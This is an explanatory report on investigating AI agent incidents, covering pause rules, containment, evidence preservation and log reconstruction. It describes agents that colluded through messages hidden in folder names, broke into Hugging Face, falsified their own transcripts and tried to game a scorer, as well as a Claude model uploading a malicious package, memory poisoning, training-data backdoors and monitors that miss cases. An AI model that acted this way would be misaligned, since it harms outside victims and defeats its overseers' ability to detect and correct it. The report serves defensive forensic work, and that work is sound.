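OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to its most severe alerts. Its monitors now read agents' written reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same two 30-minute limits, so up to an hour may pass between the behaviour and the pause even when both are met.

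The earlier example shows why such a rule can make sense even though most alerts are false. Suppose staff can dismiss nine out of ten false alarms after half an hour of checking, and never dismiss a genuine one. Of the 10,094 alerts per million runs, 95 genuine ones and about 1,000 false ones remain. An unresolved alert then has an 8.7 per cent chance of being genuine, just over the 7.5 per cent threshold. If staff can dismiss only eight out of ten, the chance is 4.5 per cent and the rule causes too many pauses. The rule's value therefore depends on how quickly staff can investigate, and so on whether they can find and understand the transcripts.

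If the July 19 alert had counted as one of the most severe, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. The rule might also have changed the outcome on June 27, but that is less certain because the responders thought they understood what they were seeing. Staff who feel sure that an alert is harmless can still dismiss it within the half hour.

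The rule still relies on people. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody responds to the alert, and on tools that would let responders stop every run of a given evaluation at once. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. The monitors are also fallible, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told Fortune that the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

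Risking a missed violation to avoid stopping legitimate work may be a reasonable default for a bank's routine transfers, but it is a poor one when an agent may be changing the code that protects every customer's account. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at Barclays, describe in *MI9* a system for supervising agents that includes four levels of containment. One part of the system checks sequences of actions against rules, such as a rule that a manager must approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds. When records arrive too far out of order, this part is designed to miss a violation rather than report a false one, because Wang and colleagues consider stopping legitimate work by mistake to be often the more harmful error.

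### Grading the response in advance

OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers when to pause, but not how far a response should go beyond that. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three classes of containment for incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Class 0 covers measures up to the scale of a single datacenter, such as closer monitoring, isolating a system or an automatic kill switch. Class 1 restricts wider infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power, which could harm billions of people.

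Everything the payments company might do falls into Class 0, and so does everything OpenAI did in July. A Class 0 incident can still be serious. One of Gruetzemacher's examples is an agent that spreads malware from a datacenter before its operators terminate it.

The threshold for each class should be roughly proportional to the damage that its measures would cause. This resembles the formula above with the value of watching left out, except that Gruetzemacher ties the decision to the damage an incident causes, while the formula uses the harm still expected. Read literally, a damage threshold could make responders wait for losses they might have prevented. On the night of July 11, that could have meant waiting until most of the break-in was over.

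Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidental loss of control from cases where an AI is deliberately working against people. Accidents call for circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. If a breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. Against an adversarial AI, people authorise each restriction deliberately and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, since lifting it sooner would bring back the original danger.

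Responders have to choose between these approaches before they know which kind of incident they have. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework and concedes that telling the two kinds apart in practice needs more work. A sensible compromise is to stop the agents quickly, without waiting for a senior decision, as if the cause were an accident, but to assume when restarting them that they will persist as an adversary would. In July OpenAI did roughly the first half of this, but it restarted the evaluations after fixing the route it knew about, without checking whether the agents would look for another.

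In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a policy research organisation, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in AI companies' published safety frameworks. They want developers to write down escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher's classes help decide how severe a measure the situation can justify, and the RAND proposals are meant to ensure that someone is ready to carry it out.

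Neither specifies which behaviour should prompt an engineer on night duty to start the process. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* comes closer with a graded scale of warning signs. Isolated incidents in real use are Level 2, consistent patterns across different deployments are Level 3, and Level 4 includes evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. The payments company would probably place its single altered login check at Level 2, because it can't see whether the developer's other customers have found anything similar. Only the developer is likely to notice a Level 3 pattern, and only if its customers report what they find.

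OpenAI is now drafting its own triggers, each tied to a severity level and a required response. They include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and circumvention of another company's security controls. None of them requires proof of harm or intent. Under such a list, the messages an internal team saw in late May would have been enough to justify escalation, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

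## Saving the model, its records and its surroundings

Suppose the payments company decides to pause its sixty agents. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), guidance from an industry group, calls for forensic copies before containment. But copying sixty workspaces could take an hour, and the agents would hold working credentials throughout. The company can avoid most of this problem by freezing the workspaces first. Each agent usually works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. Freezing a container takes seconds and suspends its programs but, unlike a shutdown, leaves its memory and files in place. The company can then revoke the frozen agents' credentials and block their connections without any agent reacting, and take as long as it needs to copy the workspaces.

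Many container systems automatically replace any container that stops responding, and scheduled jobs delete old logs and temporary files, so somebody has to switch both off before freezing anything. Containment can also destroy evidence if it comes too early. For agents with memory, the Coalition's short-term measures include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. If the company did that before making copies, it would delete a planted note along with the proof that the note had existed.

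### What disappears first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt the order of volatility from ordinary computer forensics into nine layers of AI evidence. The shortest-lived layer is the memory of the chips that run the model. It holds activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text, and a cache of results for the current conversation. New requests soon overwrite both. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider recovery largely aspirational unless the developer had already set up recording tools. A developer who has the weights and the exact text can compute nearly the same numbers again, which makes the loss less serious.

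The exact text the model saw at each step, known as the context window, is therefore worth more effort to save. Without it, investigators can't tell whether the agent ever saw a planted instruction. In long sessions, the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary drops an instruction never to weaken login checks and the agent then weakens them, the full chat history will make the agent look disobedient even though it no longer had the instruction. AI Investigations (2026), an unsigned early-stage playbook, treats what compaction deleted as the central question in one of its cases.

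Network traffic and tool calls in progress come next, and responders can save them only if they are already recording. The host computer's memory holds the harness's working state, such as queued tasks and messages that agents have not yet written to disk. Standard forensic tools can copy this memory, but tools for interpreting the AI software's data in it are still immature. AI Investigations sensibly advises a team that has never copied a running program's memory not to spend the first hour learning how.

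The files inside the containers are easier to save. They include scripts the agent wrote and ran, test results and abandoned drafts, which can show what it did between recorded tool calls. Responders should copy the whole workspace, because they don't yet know which files matter.

The payments company's agent altered the login check nineteen days ago, so its live state is gone and the logs are the best evidence left. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If similar terms applied here, the company would have eleven days before the developer's copy was deleted. AI Investigations recommends writing to the model provider on the first day to ask for longer retention, naming the account and the period. The company should send similar requests to the other services the agents used, such as the code host and the bug tracker.

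### What the logs should hold

In a framework published in August 2025, Ezell and colleagues call for a separate record of the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and other code around the model. A combined log might show only that a failed test went in and a weakened login check came out. Separate logs could show that the surrounding code had cut off the test's error message before the model read it, which would point to a software fault.

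Each record should include a timestamp, anonymised user and session identifiers, and the name of the model or component that produced it. The framework also matches records to possible causes. User prompts and outside documents help explain the circumstances of the task, and logs from the surrounding code can reveal faults in the system's design. The model's written reasoning and actions are relevant to every kind of cause.

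Tool records should include both failed and successful calls, what each tool returned, and how the agent got access to it. Ezell and colleagues also want records of each tool's state before, during and after use. For the payments company, this means recording the code repository and its tests as they were before the agent used them.

Their example of what happens without such records is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public advisories described the attack but did not establish whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The two failures may need different fixes, and choosing the right fix requires the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

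The Coalition for Secure AI says that operators must keep the model's raw outputs, because the same input may not produce them again. It also recommends saving logs from the web servers and databases that the agents used. These logs are especially valuable if the agents could not write to them, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts.

### The parts that make up the agent

The next group of evidence lasts longer, but people and software routinely update most of it. Responders need the versions in use nineteen days ago as well as today's.

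| What to save | Question it answers | What responders lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Which exact model acted? | The chance to run or examine the suspect model |
| Adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model | Did later customisation introduce the behaviour? | A way to separate a fault in the base model from one in the customisation |
| Tokenizer and chat template, which convert a conversation into the model's numerical input | Did the model receive the text that people saw? | Evidence of instructions added on the way to the model |
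| System prompt and startup files | What standing instructions did the agent have? | A way to tell disobedience from obedience to a bad instruction |
| Sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the choice of words | How likely was this output? | A fair estimate of how often the behaviour occurs |
| Versions of the harness and the software running the model | Did the surrounding code alter an input or an action? | A way to distinguish a software bug from the model's own choice |
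| Tool definitions and permissions | What could the agent do, and what instructions came with its tools? | Evidence of a malicious or altered tool description |
| Memory stores | What did earlier sessions leave behind? | Evidence of an instruction planted long before the harm |
| Retrieved documents | What did the agent read before it acted? | The best evidence of prompt injection |

The company needs to save a copy of each document the model retrieved as well as the link, because somebody may edit or delete the page. It needs dated snapshots of the model's memory for the same reason. With only today's copy, it can't tell whether a suspicious note was there nineteen days ago or whether another note has since disappeared.

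### Why the weights are not enough

Matsuoka makes the fullest case for saving everything listed in the table. His paper bases its central scenario on "Order 66", the command in *Star Wars* that makes soldiers with hidden implants turn on their commanders. In the AI version, many agents carry a rule that stays dormant until an ordinary-looking email or document activates it. The paper is a threat analysis based on other people's experiments and incident reports. Matsuoka ran no attack himself and found no public case of the complete scenario.

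The rule need not be in the weights. Matsuoka describes an attack in two stages, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$m_1=\text{Write}(m_0,\,r \mid s), \qquad a=\pi_\theta\big(x,\,t,\,\text{Retrieve}(m_1,t)\big)$$

Here *m*₀ is the agent's memory before the attack. A planted text *s* causes the agent to store the rule *r*, which changes its memory to *m*₁. Later the agent receives an ordinary input *x* along with the trigger *t*, retrieves the rule and takes the harmful action *a*. The agent's way of choosing actions is *π*, and the model's weights are *θ*, which stay the same throughout.

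Suppose an agent at the payments company read a bug report and saved a note recommending that agents drop the expiry check whenever login tests are unreliable. A week later, another agent ran into an unreliable login test, found the note and followed it. If someone has since deleted the note from the shared memory, investigators who saved only the weights will have a model that exactly matches the developer's original and probably behaves well in every test.

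AgentPoison, one of the experiments Matsuoka cites, planted conditional behaviour in agents' memories or document stores without changing the models. The attacks succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on average, with fewer than one record in a thousand poisoned. In May 2026, criminals used agents' startup files in an attack called Mini Shai-Hulud, which compromised about 323 software packages. The attack added commands to the configuration of coding agents so that a program for stealing credentials ran again at the start of each session.

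Matsuoka therefore asks investigators to hash all the parts in the table, along with plugins, automatic startup commands, and any summaries or past "experiences" the agent has stored. They should keep the whole set even after finding a cause, because malicious code in a plugin, for example, would neither prove nor rule out a backdoor in the weights.

### Evidence from training

If the fault lies in the weights, the explanation is in the developer's training records. Earlier checkpoints can show when the behaviour first appeared, so investigators can concentrate on what happened between the last checkpoint without it and the first one with it. If they had only the final model, they would have to search the entire training history.

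Optimizer state is the running statistics that the training program keeps for each weight and uses to decide how far to adjust it. With this state, the developer can resume training from an old checkpoint much as the original run would have continued, perhaps leaving out a suspect batch of data. If the state wasn't saved, training can still restart, but any difference in the result might come from the restart.

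The training data can show whether somebody planted examples. The developer needs all of it, in the order it was used in training. In an experiment by Souly and colleagues that Matsuoka cites, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. A random sample of one per cent of the training documents would include only two or three of the planted ones, which would be easy to miss.

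Training can teach bad behaviour even without poisoned data. Developers train coding models in practice environments, where reward code scores each attempt. If that code gave full marks whenever the tests passed, it may have rewarded the model for deleting inconvenient checks. Investigators need the reward code and the environments to find out, because the finished weights don't record what the developer rewarded. They also need a list of the agent transcripts used in later training, since a newer model may have learned the same habit from them.

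### Proving that nothing has changed

Responders should hash each file as they collect it, as they would a disk image. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. Responders can list the hashes in a manifest and then hash the manifest, which gives one short value for the whole collection.

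Logs need a slightly different treatment because they keep growing. *SoK* recommends hash-chaining, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

$$h_n=H(h_{n-1},\,e_n)$$

Here *eₙ* is the newest entry, *H* is the hash function and *hₙ* is the result. If somebody changes entry 500, every hash from that point on stops matching. An intruder who controls the entire log could recompute them all, so the system should regularly send the latest hash to another machine.

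A digital signature adds evidence of who created a file. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) presents the coalition's guidance on signing models as a way to prevent tampering before deployment. A signature made at release can also help after an incident. If the suspect model's weights don't match the signature, somebody changed or replaced them after signing. If they match, any fault in the weights was already there when the developer signed them.

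None of these methods can establish that a record was true when it was written. An agent that writes its own log can enter a false account, and a matching hash will show only that the account hasn't changed since. The harness or another outside system should therefore write the log, and the agent should not have permission to edit it.

The copies also need protection from deletion. Write-once storage accepts new files but prevents existing ones from being changed or deleted until a set date. It should belong to a separate account whose credentials the agents have never held. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) cites an entry in the AI Incident Database about a Claude Code agent that reportedly deleted DataTalks.Club's production database and its snapshots. A snapshot offers little protection if the same credentials can delete both it and the original. Matsuoka recommends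 keeping at least one recovery copy offline or under separate administration.

Chain of custody is the record of who held, copied or changed each item. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), which examines programs for running language models on one's own computer, recommends that investigators record every step from the first copy to the final analysis. For a snapshot of a memory store, the record should give the exact time it was taken and whether the agents were still writing to the store. The record must also cover later access to the saved weights.

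Evidence labels should describe what happened without guessing why. For example, "Login change and review, day 1" is a better label than "sabotage and cover-up". *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal on a discussion forum, recommends securing evidence before a preferred explanation becomes the official account.

### How much storage this takes

Very large models are cheaper to save than their size suggests. Suppose the suspect model has a trillion parameters, or individual weights, and the developer stores each in two bytes. A common training method also keeps a more precise copy of each parameter and two running averages, at four bytes apiece. The totals are:

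$$10^{12}\times 2\text{ bytes}=2\text{ TB}$$

$$10^{12}\times(2+4+4+4)\text{ bytes}=14\text{ TB}$$

Copying the weights over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes, and copying the full training state would take about three hours. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, storing the full state would cost $350 a month and storing a hundred such checkpoints would cost $35,000, less than a tenth of the value of the computing credits METR estimates it used in six days.

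The logs are smaller still. If each of the sixty agents read and wrote five million new tokens (pieces of words) a day, at about four bytes each, nineteen days of text would take up roughly 23 gigabytes, just over one per cent of the space the weights need. The training text could be larger than the full training state, since 20 trillion tokens would take up around 80 terabytes, but the developer already had to store it to train the model.

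### Privacy and the duty to delete

Keeping the logs is harder to justify, because the payments company's transcripts may include customers' names, card numbers and passwords, and collecting them in one place creates an attractive target for attackers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, accepts that logging conflicts with privacy obligations but recommends keeping the logs and protecting them as archives of sensitive data. Ezell and colleagues propose putting redacted versions in incident reports and giving investigators the fuller records on request.

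Replacing each card number with a keyed hash redacts it but still lets investigators see when the same number recurs. Nobody can compute a keyed hash without the secret key, so the numbers stay hidden as long as the key is kept out of the archive. A hash without a key is easy to reverse, because the first six digits of a sixteen-digit card number usually identify the issuer and the last is a check digit, which leaves only a billion possibilities. An ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes and recover the number.

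Write-once storage also conflicts with requests for deletion. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as the need to defend a legal claim. The company can prepare by encrypting each customer's records with a separate key and keeping the keys where it can delete them. Destroying a key makes that customer's records unreadable but leaves the encrypted files and their hashes intact. The evidence in those records is still lost, so lawyers should decide whether an exception applies before anyone destroys a key.

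Other laws require companies to keep records. The EU AI Act, which applies in stages, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and their providers to report serious incidents. Standard Intelligence, a compliance website, reads Article 73(6) as forbidding a provider from changing the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes before it has informed the authorities. It therefore recommends preserving evidence before any rollback, unless the system is actively causing harm. A coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the payments company may have to rely on its own policy and contract.

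### When the records or the weights are out of reach

Companies often discover during an incident that they never collected the logs. Amazon Web Services (2026) warns that its customers lack prompt logs, model version histories and records of agents' decisions, and says of such evidence, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." The payments company would still have some indirect evidence, because its version-control system records each change to the code and its bills may show when the agents were running and how much text they processed. These records could identify the session that altered the login check, but they would not show what the agent had read.

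Protecting privacy can cause the same problem. Some developers offer approved customers a zero-retention agreement, under which the developer normally stores none of their inputs or outputs. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that a full investigation may then be impossible. A customer with such an agreement needs to keep its own transcripts, because the developer won't have copies.

The weights are harder to save. A company that runs an openly available model on its own machines can copy them, but the payments company can't, because it uses its model through an API, a connection for sending text and receiving replies. It can save every request and reply, the sampling settings and the version name the service reports. It can also ask for a fixed, dated version, which is safer because the developer may switch a general name to a newer model. But even a dated name doesn't prove which weights,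 adapters and filters handled a particular request.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difficulty with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer, which has the weights and training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned examples. The firm can show from its own records that a suspicious document in its retrieval store doesn't reproduce the behaviour. A regulator with only transcripts and version names cannot tell whether the fault is in the model or its inputs. It later learns that the developer has already updated the model.

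Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable and dated link between an output and the model, settings and retrieved material that produced it. They consider this capability missing, and the AI Act does not define it either. For now, the payments company's best substitute is a contract that requires the developer, on request, to save the model version that served the company's account during a named period and send the company the file's hash. Months later, the company could use the hash to check that outside investigators were examining the same file. It would still have to take the developer's word that this was the model that changed the login service.

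## Reconstructing events from logs and transcripts

Once the payments company has saved its records, investigators have to work out from them what the agents did. The obvious place to start is the transcript of the session that changed the login check. It contains the agent's tool calls, many of which other systems also recorded, and the agent's explanation of them, which no other system can confirm. Investigators need to keep actions and explanations separate from the beginning, because a summary that mixes them makes the explanations look as well established as the actions.

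### Building the timeline

The most useful reference points for a timeline are events recorded by systems the agents could not edit. At the payments company, the version-control system recorded when the login change arrived, and the test server recorded which tests ran. Investigators can convert the timestamps in these records to one time zone and use them to place the events in the transcript.

Clocks on different machines rarely agree. If the transcript puts a change at 14:02:10 and the version-control system received it at 14:03:40, the agent's clock was probably about 90 seconds slow, and investigators can add 90 seconds to the other times in that session. A network delay could also explain a single gap, so they should look for the same difference in several events that appear in both records. When timestamps don't establish the order of events, investigators can sometimes infer it from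 how the events depend on each other. For example, an agent can't have copied a sentence from a note before the note existed.

Some records contain few timestamps. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated OpenAI's July incident. The transcripts they received gave only approximate start and end times for each run, and many runs lasted days. They estimated when each action happened and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times. Twenty checks would reveal a large systematic error, but they can't guarantee the order of two actions a minute apart.

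The next job is to compare each important statement in the transcript with an independent record. Suppose the payments company finds the following:

| In the agent's transcript | In a record the agent could not edit | What investigators can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| It deletes the expiry check | Version control received the same change, once the clocks are aligned | The agent made the change |
| It reports that all the tests passed | The test server ran only one file of tests | The report was false, perhaps through carelessness |
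| It writes that the check was making a test unreliable | That test had failed four times the same morning | The explanation fits the facts but may not be the reason |
| It mentions no contact with other agents | The memory store's log shows it opening a note eleven minutes earlier | The note may have influenced it, so its author matters |

An action that appears only in the transcript may not have happened, or the system log may have missed it. An action that appears only in the system log deserves more attention, because the transcript has left something out. Such an omission can be accidental rather than an attempt at concealment. During the July incident, containers sometimes reset and wiped the most recent part of an agent's transcript, and METR estimates that it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.

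A timeline should also include events that nobody can explain. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of OpenAI's agents stopped at once, including all those METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. METR suspects that some outside process killed them but doesn't know which. If the timeline left this out, a reader would probably assume that the attack faded because Hugging Face locked the agents out, but the lockout happened a day later.

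### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face had to investigate as the victim, using platform logs that showed what had reached its own servers. While shutting the intruders out, it also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside sandbox that the agents had taken over and used as a base. According to the company's summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, it matched commands in the recovered logs with effects in its own to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters.

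The actions were spread very unevenly over time. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them took place on July 11, about one every eleven seconds.

Nobody could have kept up with that by hand, so Hugging Face had AI agents analyse the log. They finished in hours what the company says would usually take days. Hugging Face had first tried commercial models through their developers' APIs, but the analysis meant sending them real attack commands and malicious code. The developers' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of the commands the attacking agents had encrypted.

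METR ran into the same obstacle while working inside OpenAI, which had to switch off its own model's filters for the investigation. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. The payments company could test this in an afternoon by giving its preferred model an old malware sample.

Server logs are much better evidence of actions than of motives. Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal the solutions to their test. METR, which could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents could already generate the hidden strings that counted as proof of success, which would be very hard to guess from the server logs alone. They held back because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their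 transcripts and disqualify any agent that had taken a shortcut.

Even the fuller accounts differ in places. METR describes an agent finding two working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, whereas OpenAI describes an agent finding 14. These are probably the same discovery counted differently, but anyone combining the accounts would have to check the records to be sure.

### Following messages between agents

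Reading one agent's transcript can't establish collusion. The transcript may show that the agent received a message without showing who wrote it, who else read it or what they did next. It may not even be clear that there was a message. OpenAI's agents put messages in the names of folders in the Artifactory package service, so an agent reading them could look like it was browsing for software.

An agent's part in a joint plan can also look like mere incompetence. Some of OpenAI's agents volunteered to crash the programs they were supposed to break into, which almost guaranteed that they would fail their own tasks. The agents on the board wanted to know whether a crashed program would restart as an easier version they had prepared, and "recruiters" among them pressed agents that were low on computing budget to try it. Someone who read only one of those transcripts might conclude that the agent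 had botched its work.

Investigators trace this kind of cooperation by linking each message to the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it, then checking what the readers did next. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that began with a single coordinator, sometimes through intermediaries. The last agent in such a chain may never have dealt with the coordinator directly.

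METR worked from a copy of the board's storage area and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. The storage area held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million had names beginning with the two letters that agents used to mark their messages, and most of these were fragments of larger files. Pieced together, they made more than 70,000 messages and files. To check whether important agents were missing from the transcripts, METR took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity.

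It had taken three visits to get that far. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Later it searched for every agent that had used the board during the period and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. The recurring word "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent, usually the one that had organised hundreds of the others, but until the third visit METR thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

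The larger collection also showed how quickly the board grew. Late on July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, the board had about 1,200 users.

Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90 per cent soon joined the attack on Hugging Face. That figure alone doesn't prove that the board led them to join, because METR's analysis included only agents that had used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and it would help to know how many of the rest attacked Hugging Face without seeing the board. The messages' content is stronger evidence, because agents posted assignments and attack methods that other agents then carried out.

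Training may partly explain why the agents took up each other's requests so readily. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, although this test was not meant to be one of them.

The payments company has a smaller version of the problem, since one copy of its agent wrote the faulty login change and another approved it. Investigators should list everything that both copies read or wrote, including code comments, which could carry a message. A note asking the reviewer to let the change through would be good evidence of collusion. If there was no contact apart from the change itself, a shared blind spot is more likely. The company can test that explanation by checking whether the reviewing agent regularly missed similar mistakes by human programmers in the past. If it did, there is no need to suppose it was helping another copy of itself.

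### Falsified transcripts

METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent of those it examined. In general terms, the transcript showed an agent running one command when it had run another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments. Where agents explained their interest in tampering, they wanted to fool the automatic scorer and didn't mention human investigators.

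The true figure is probably higher, because the AI classifier METR used to search for falsified calls missed several, including some by the agent that had started the board. The counts also depend on definitions. A strict search found that at least 20 per cent of agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser searches found around 50 per cent.

Investigators' counts are also most likely to miss skilful falsification. METR looked for subtler cases and found none. It argues that agents able to erase all evidence of their tampering would probably have left some half-successful attempts behind. This is reasonable, but it depends on the agents not having moved quickly from crude tests to a method that worked.

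The best check on a falsified transcript is an independent log, but METR could only request data from OpenAI, not search its systems. METR mainly checked the transcripts against the message board, which the agents might also have tampered with. On July 19, agents gained enough access to make editing or deleting messages feasible, and OpenAI copied the board's contents the next day. METR saw agents try to delete messages before July 19 and saw none succeed, but it had no transcripts from that day. Hugging Face's logs are valuable partly because a separate company kept them, though the agents had broken into parts of Hugging Face too.

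### AI systems as forensic analysts

METR says most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged five million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read one and more than 160 working years to read them all. METR's team had only six days on site, so it used its roughly $400,000 of free API credits to run AI analysts, many of which directed other AI analysts.

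The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the team could check only part of them. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but it could not have done the investigation in six days without the AI analysts.

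The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, which was a less obvious problem. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first had been too severe, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

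The analysts also had a conflict of interest. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR didn't catch any of them lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Using another developer's model would have reduced the conflict but required sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines might have avoided both problems. The payments company should consider this too, because its engineers would naturally ask the suspect model to read the logs.

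Some checks on an AI analyst's work take little effort. Investigators can require the exact location in the records for every claim and have a person look up a random sample. They can also include transcripts they already understand and see whether the analyst reaches the right answer. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, tested a monitor that detects cheating against examples people had identified by hand, and still treats the monitor's counts as minimums. Anthropic, which relied heavily on AI graders in its own investigation, has more confidence in comparisons than in absolute rates. A grader that is too lenient will usually be too lenient about both sides of a comparison.

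### Searching for incidents nobody has noticed

Investigators at OpenAI and Hugging Face knew that something had happened, but Anthropic first had to find out whether there had been any incidents. It collected about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and an AI-led search found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from other evaluations with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, and identified a fourth incident among them, from January 2026. The main error seems to have been in choosing which transcripts to search.

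Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, about 1.9 per cent. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful test of the search, but a small one. A search that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The actual test was probably easier to pass than this calculation implies, because Anthropic designed the wider search knowing what the four incidents looked like.

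The search also covered only one type of incident. The payments company's agent did its damage without leaving the company's network, so a filter for signs of internet access might well have missed it. If the company asked the developer to look for similar sabotage among other customers, the developer would have to search for something like deleted security checks. Honest programmers delete those too, usually for good reasons, so the second stage would require far more judgement.

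### How far to trust written reasoning

In OpenAI's incident, the written reasoning was the best evidence of motive. The agents wrote openly about faking their records, and METR noticed that they made no apparent effort to disguise the reasoning itself. METR isn't sure why. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning, so the agents may never have learned to hide it from a scorer.

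During one of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were simulated. It now regrets making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

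The transcript already contained reasons for doubt. The model wrote that PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups smelled "like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that uploading to the real site would be wrong, then that it was fairly confident the site was simulated. In five places, it responded to evidence of a real network by noting that its next step would work either way.

Anthropic tested new monitors that read written reasoning. The monitors caught the other main incidents but missed this one, because the same reasoning led them to classify it as causing no real harm. Human readers can make the same mistake. One precaution is to read the actions first, with the reasoning removed, and write down what they suggest before reading the model's explanation.

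A model's written reasoning still usually reveals more than what it tells its users. AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time, and it often presented the work as benign while discussing sabotage in its reasoning. The payments company should therefore give the agent's reasoning more weight than the change log, where the agent called its edit a tidy-up.

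The reasoning may be getting less complete, however. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems of about six minutes. A separate test on a broader set of tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, put Astra's limit at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

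Deleting an expiry check takes much less thought than 40 minutes of competition maths, although maths problems differ from sabotage. A model with this ability could decide to delete the check for a bad reason without writing that reason down. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of innocence than it was a year ago.

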